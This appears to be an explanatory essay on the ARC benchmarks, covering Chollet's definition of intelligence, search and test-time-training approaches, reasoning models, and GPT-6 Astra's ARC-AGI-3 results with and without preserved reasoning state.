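*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) includes a puzzle with three demonstrations. In each "before" grid, a frame surrounds a pattern, and a few isolated colored cells lie outside the frame. The answer is the framed pattern, rotated or mirrored to match the cells outside.

In a smaller version of the task, the frame always contains the same 3-by-3 square, with red in the top left corner, blue in the top right, and green in the middle of the bottom row. One red cell and one blue cell lie outside the frame, at two corners of an otherwise empty square.

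| Grid | Red cell outside | Blue cell outside | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Top right | Bottom right | The framed square, turned a quarter turn clockwise |
| Demonstration 2 | Top right | Top left | The framed square, with left and right swapped |
| New grid | Bottom left | Top left | ? |

The first demonstration fits both "turn the square clockwise" and "turn or mirror the square until its red and blue cells match the ones outside". The first rule is simpler. A program that solves the real puzzle could drop fourteen lines of code if it used one fixed orientation instead of trying all eight. A learner that favors short rules would therefore choose the first rule, but the second demonstration contradicts it.

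In the new grid, only a quarter turn counterclockwise puts red at the bottom left and blue at the top left. This turn also moves the green cell to the middle of the right column. Neither demonstration used this turn, so a learner that copied one of the earlier answers would be wrong. Guessing would not help either, since there are a billion ways to fill nine cells with ten colors.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

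In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared people and programs at chess or video games, because a program's skill at one task depends heavily on what its designers built in and how much it practiced. With unlimited prior knowledge or training data, designers can raise that skill as far as they like without making the program any better at handling something new. He proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, given how hard and how varied those skills are.

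Two learners may both need three examples to learn a rule, but they are not equally efficient if one of them has already practiced on a million similar problems. Chollet tried to make the comparison fair by limiting the knowledge that the ARC puzzles require to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. It includes the idea that objects persist, simple geometry, and the difference between inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to old puzzles should not help with new ones.

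### From search to training on the test puzzle

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-coded grid operations. This approach dominated for the next three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run later competitions.

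Such a program has a library of operations, such as "crop to the frame" or "mirror", and keeps any sequence of them that reproduces all the demonstrations. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three steps and ten billion of five. If the library has no operation for comparing a pattern with the cells around it, the program cannot solve the framed-square puzzle, no matter how long it searches. Its prior knowledge is in its vocabulary, as with Winston's program.

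Search is at least cheap. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs and keeps a weighted set of answers, much like an approximate Bayesian learner. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, released in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The program solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle.

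The problem for statistical methods was instead that each puzzle has only a few demonstrations. Language models trained only to predict text did badly on ARC-AGI-1, and increasing their size and training data hardly helped. One solution was to make more puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes programs that generate unlimited new examples of known rules, and a project, BARC, in which a language model wrote more of these programs. BARC trained one network to write a program for the hidden rule and another to produce the answer grid directly.

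In 2024, a team called the ARChitects also trained their network on the test puzzle itself. They could do this because the demonstrations come with answers. Such methods, known as test-time training, work roughly as follows.

1. Hide the answer to one demonstration and use it as a practice question. A puzzle with three demonstrations gives three practice puzzles.
2. Turn or mirror all the grids of a practice puzzle in the same way. The puzzle still has a consistent rule, so each one yields eight versions, for a total of 24. Swapping colors yields many more.
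3. Train the network briefly on these practice puzzles.
4. Have it produce several answers to the real question. The ARChitects ranked the answers by how probable their network found them when it saw the puzzle in different orientations.

The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Like MAML, their method combined good starting weights with a little training on each new task.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for these methods. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24%, after training a network with 4 billion weights on synthetic puzzles and then on each test puzzle's demonstrations. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger combined their search program with the NVIDIA team's network and scored 31.53%. The released version of the network later scored 29.72% alone, so the search seems to have added little.

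A network can make some progress without much outside data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from random starting weights on about a thousand puzzles, including the demonstrations from its test puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the network had to recombine concepts more than discover them.

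### Reasoning models and the end of the first two versions

OpenAI's o1 and o3, from late 2024, were the first language models to make substantial progress on ARC-AGI-1. Both write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another if it fails. Ellis's method divided this work between a language model that proposed rules and a separate program that weighed them by probability. A reasoning model does both jobs without calculating explicit probabilities.

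Some recent systems check candidate rules by running code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open-weight model each write and test programs for the hidden rule. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics cards with no internet access.

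On December 4, 2026, the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen had the highest score, 91.25%, up from 24% the previous year. The largest commercial models, which do not have to run on competition hardware, had already passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. On ARC-AGI-1, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all score 98.5%. Both versions are effectively saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

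These scores do not show that the models learn as efficiently as Chollet wanted. The Foundation believes that the leading models had trained on many ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code in its reasoning, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, even though the test prompt represented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or colors.

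*ARC-AGI-3* also describes how a developer could turn the puzzles into an ordinary large-data problem. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions by computer and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most rules a new puzzle could contain will resemble one the model has practiced. The model would then need only three demonstrations for the same reason that the prototype network needed only one drawing of a new letter. The Foundation does not know how much of this any company did.

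### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, has no demonstrations. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 16 colors. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the option to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and must discover the goal and what each key does by playing. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models and half are for the competition.

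The score depends on action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. On each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The score for the level is

(human moves / AI moves)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25%. Time spent reasoning costs nothing.

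At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves. A model that finished every level just within that limit would still score 4%, so these models must have failed to finish most levels.

The Foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily finish every game.

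### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the standard setup and 99.9% with a second setup. In the standard setup, the model decides at each move what to write down for later, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The second setup uses OpenAI's own software to keep the model's unseen reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it gets long.

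OpenAI had already found that this mattered. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game, while no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup. For Astra, preserving the reasoning also mattered more than reasoning more. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software, well above its best score in the standard setup.

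News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard setup. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. It is fairer to compare the models' standard scores, and the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still a large improvement in two months. The later models in this table, whose standard scores come from Faisal's report, show a similar gap between the two setups.

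| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra, run at maximum reasoning effort with its reasoning state preserved, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish the games would still need many more moves than a person.

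The comparison slightly favors the model. The human players were members of the public, paid $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it in few moves. They had about 20 minutes per game and could test a long plan only by keeping it in memory or playing it. Even so, earlier models with the same advantages had failed. Astra must have worked out the rules from few moves, because a player that was still guessing could not have finished in so few.

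### The notes Astra wrote

In the standard setup, Astra developed a compact notation for its notes. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens colored mechanisms, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 refer to colors, and the order of the steps matters. Another note matched each operation to the coordinates of its control, so the model would not have to find the control again. In a different game, a note listed the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

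When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added one for combat and one that predicted the guards' patrols. Another program compared these predictions with what happened on the screen.

A rule-based system of the 1970s would have stored its knowledge in a similar form, as explicit statements about objects and what happens to them. But Winston had to choose in advance the terms his program could use to describe blocks, such as "supporting" and "touching", whereas Astra introduced its own terms to suit each game. It could do so because of its training, so here a statistical learner produced explicit rules. It is less clear how much Astra's play depends on those rules. In the standard setup, the notes are the only part of its earlier reasoning that it keeps, but it plays far better when it also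 keeps the part that outsiders cannot read.

### Elimination in games without chance

Other researchers have built systems whose rules are easier to inspect. In *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a rulebook in English and translates it into a program that predicts the next screen. After each move, the system compares the prediction with the real screen. If they differ, the language model revises the rulebook or the program, and the system accepts the new version only if it reproduces every screen so far.

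This is hypothesis elimination again, and Zhao and colleagues show that Bayes' rule would add little to it. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one wrong prediction rules out a rulebook. Correct predictions leave the odds between the surviving rulebooks unchanged, just as seeing ten thousand Labradors didn't change the odds between "dogs" and "animals".

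In one example, every wall so far has been in column 7. The rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit equally well, and pushing more boxes against the same walls won't show which is right. The language model can select the simpler rule, with its bias toward simplicity acting as a prior, or the player can push a box toward a wall in another column. A player who plans only with the wrong rule might never make that move, because none of its plans would lead to a situation where the rule fails. For this reason, a second version of the system keeps several rulebooks and picks one at random to guide each plan.

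With a single rulebook, the system finished all 25 public games in 44% as many moves as people needed. Similar systems have comparable results. Claude Opus 5 finished the same games in 39% as many moves as people in *Tycho* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 needed 57% as many in *Schema* (2026).

The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and designers can adjust their systems to the public games. The Foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, to show that such a score proves little. It also found that software from Duke University, developed using three public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. On the hidden games, which are a stricter test, the best competition entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in December 2026.

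### Few moves after a great deal of training

Astra's results weaken a common objection to statistical learning, that such systems cannot work out an unfamiliar rule without many new examples. Astra needed less experience of each game than most people did. However, it already had a strong bias from its training before it saw its first game, like the networks that learned new characters from one drawing. The results therefore do not show that a learner with weak assumptions can work out a rule from so little experience.

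Action efficiency covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts the experience a system gets during the game but not before it. How much relevant experience Astra had before the test is unknown. The hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, and Astra can't have memorized their solutions unless they leaked. But Astra was tested a little over five months after the public games were released, which is long enough for a developer to generate many similar games for training. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell how far Astra's ability depends on such practice. The rise in scores could come from better general reasoning, extensive practice on games, or both.

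The cost is easier to measure. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was for their time. Electricity equal to the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. Such comparisons soon go out of date, though. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost.

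The games are also unusually favorable to a learner that proposes explicit rules and discards them. Nothing happens by chance and no label is wrong, so one failed prediction is enough to reject a rule. The player can also repeat an experiment, and each level has a definite goal. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes another system that learns the games' rules as programs, acknowledges that the system would need significant changes to handle chance or continuous movement. A learner with noisy examples, such as a doctor with insulin readings from a few patients, could not reject a hypothesis so quickly and would have to weigh the evidence.

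ARC Prize describes Astra's score as progress toward generalization but does not claim the model has general intelligence, partly because the games are closed and deterministic. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require the solver to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.
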